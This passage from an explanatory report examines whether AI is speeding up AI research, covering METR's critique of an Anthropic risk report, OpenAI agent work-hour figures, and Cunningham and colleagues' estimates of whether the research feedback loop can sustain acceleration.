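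Kwa and Anthropic could both be right. If every researcher's output doubles while computing power stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and computing power is one half, research as a whole speeds up by only a third.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automates all of it.

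By mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers each ran more experiments than ever before, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

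That shift has already begun at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The evidence on judgement is mixed. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write, though this is a poor measure of judgement because the most important decision in a project may take one sentence. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the research decisions of its Mythos Preview model with those of its staff and judged the model's better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 Claude models.

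### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For the process to sustain itself when the returns to research are 1, those 6.5 points must raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

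Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had good evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger.

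The gap between 9 percent and the threshold is smaller than it looks, because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which the tools changed enormously. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it was 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the returns to research. It is about 19 percent using the estimate for chess and 11 percent using the one for computer vision. But a fourfold gain in what people get done produces a smaller gain in research, because research also needs computing power.

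Even an acceleration that crosses the threshold may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half, and progress then stalls because the second process still uses as much as before.

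They also think a fast acceleration is more likely in abilities that a program can check, such as mathematics and writing efficient code, than in the broader abilities that most jobs require. AI systems doing research could then solve the easily checked subproblems of general intelligence within months, while progress on the others, such as learning a job from experience, continued at roughly the old pace. An advance on the easily checked problems might still lead to a solution to one of the others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to make models learn efficiently during use.
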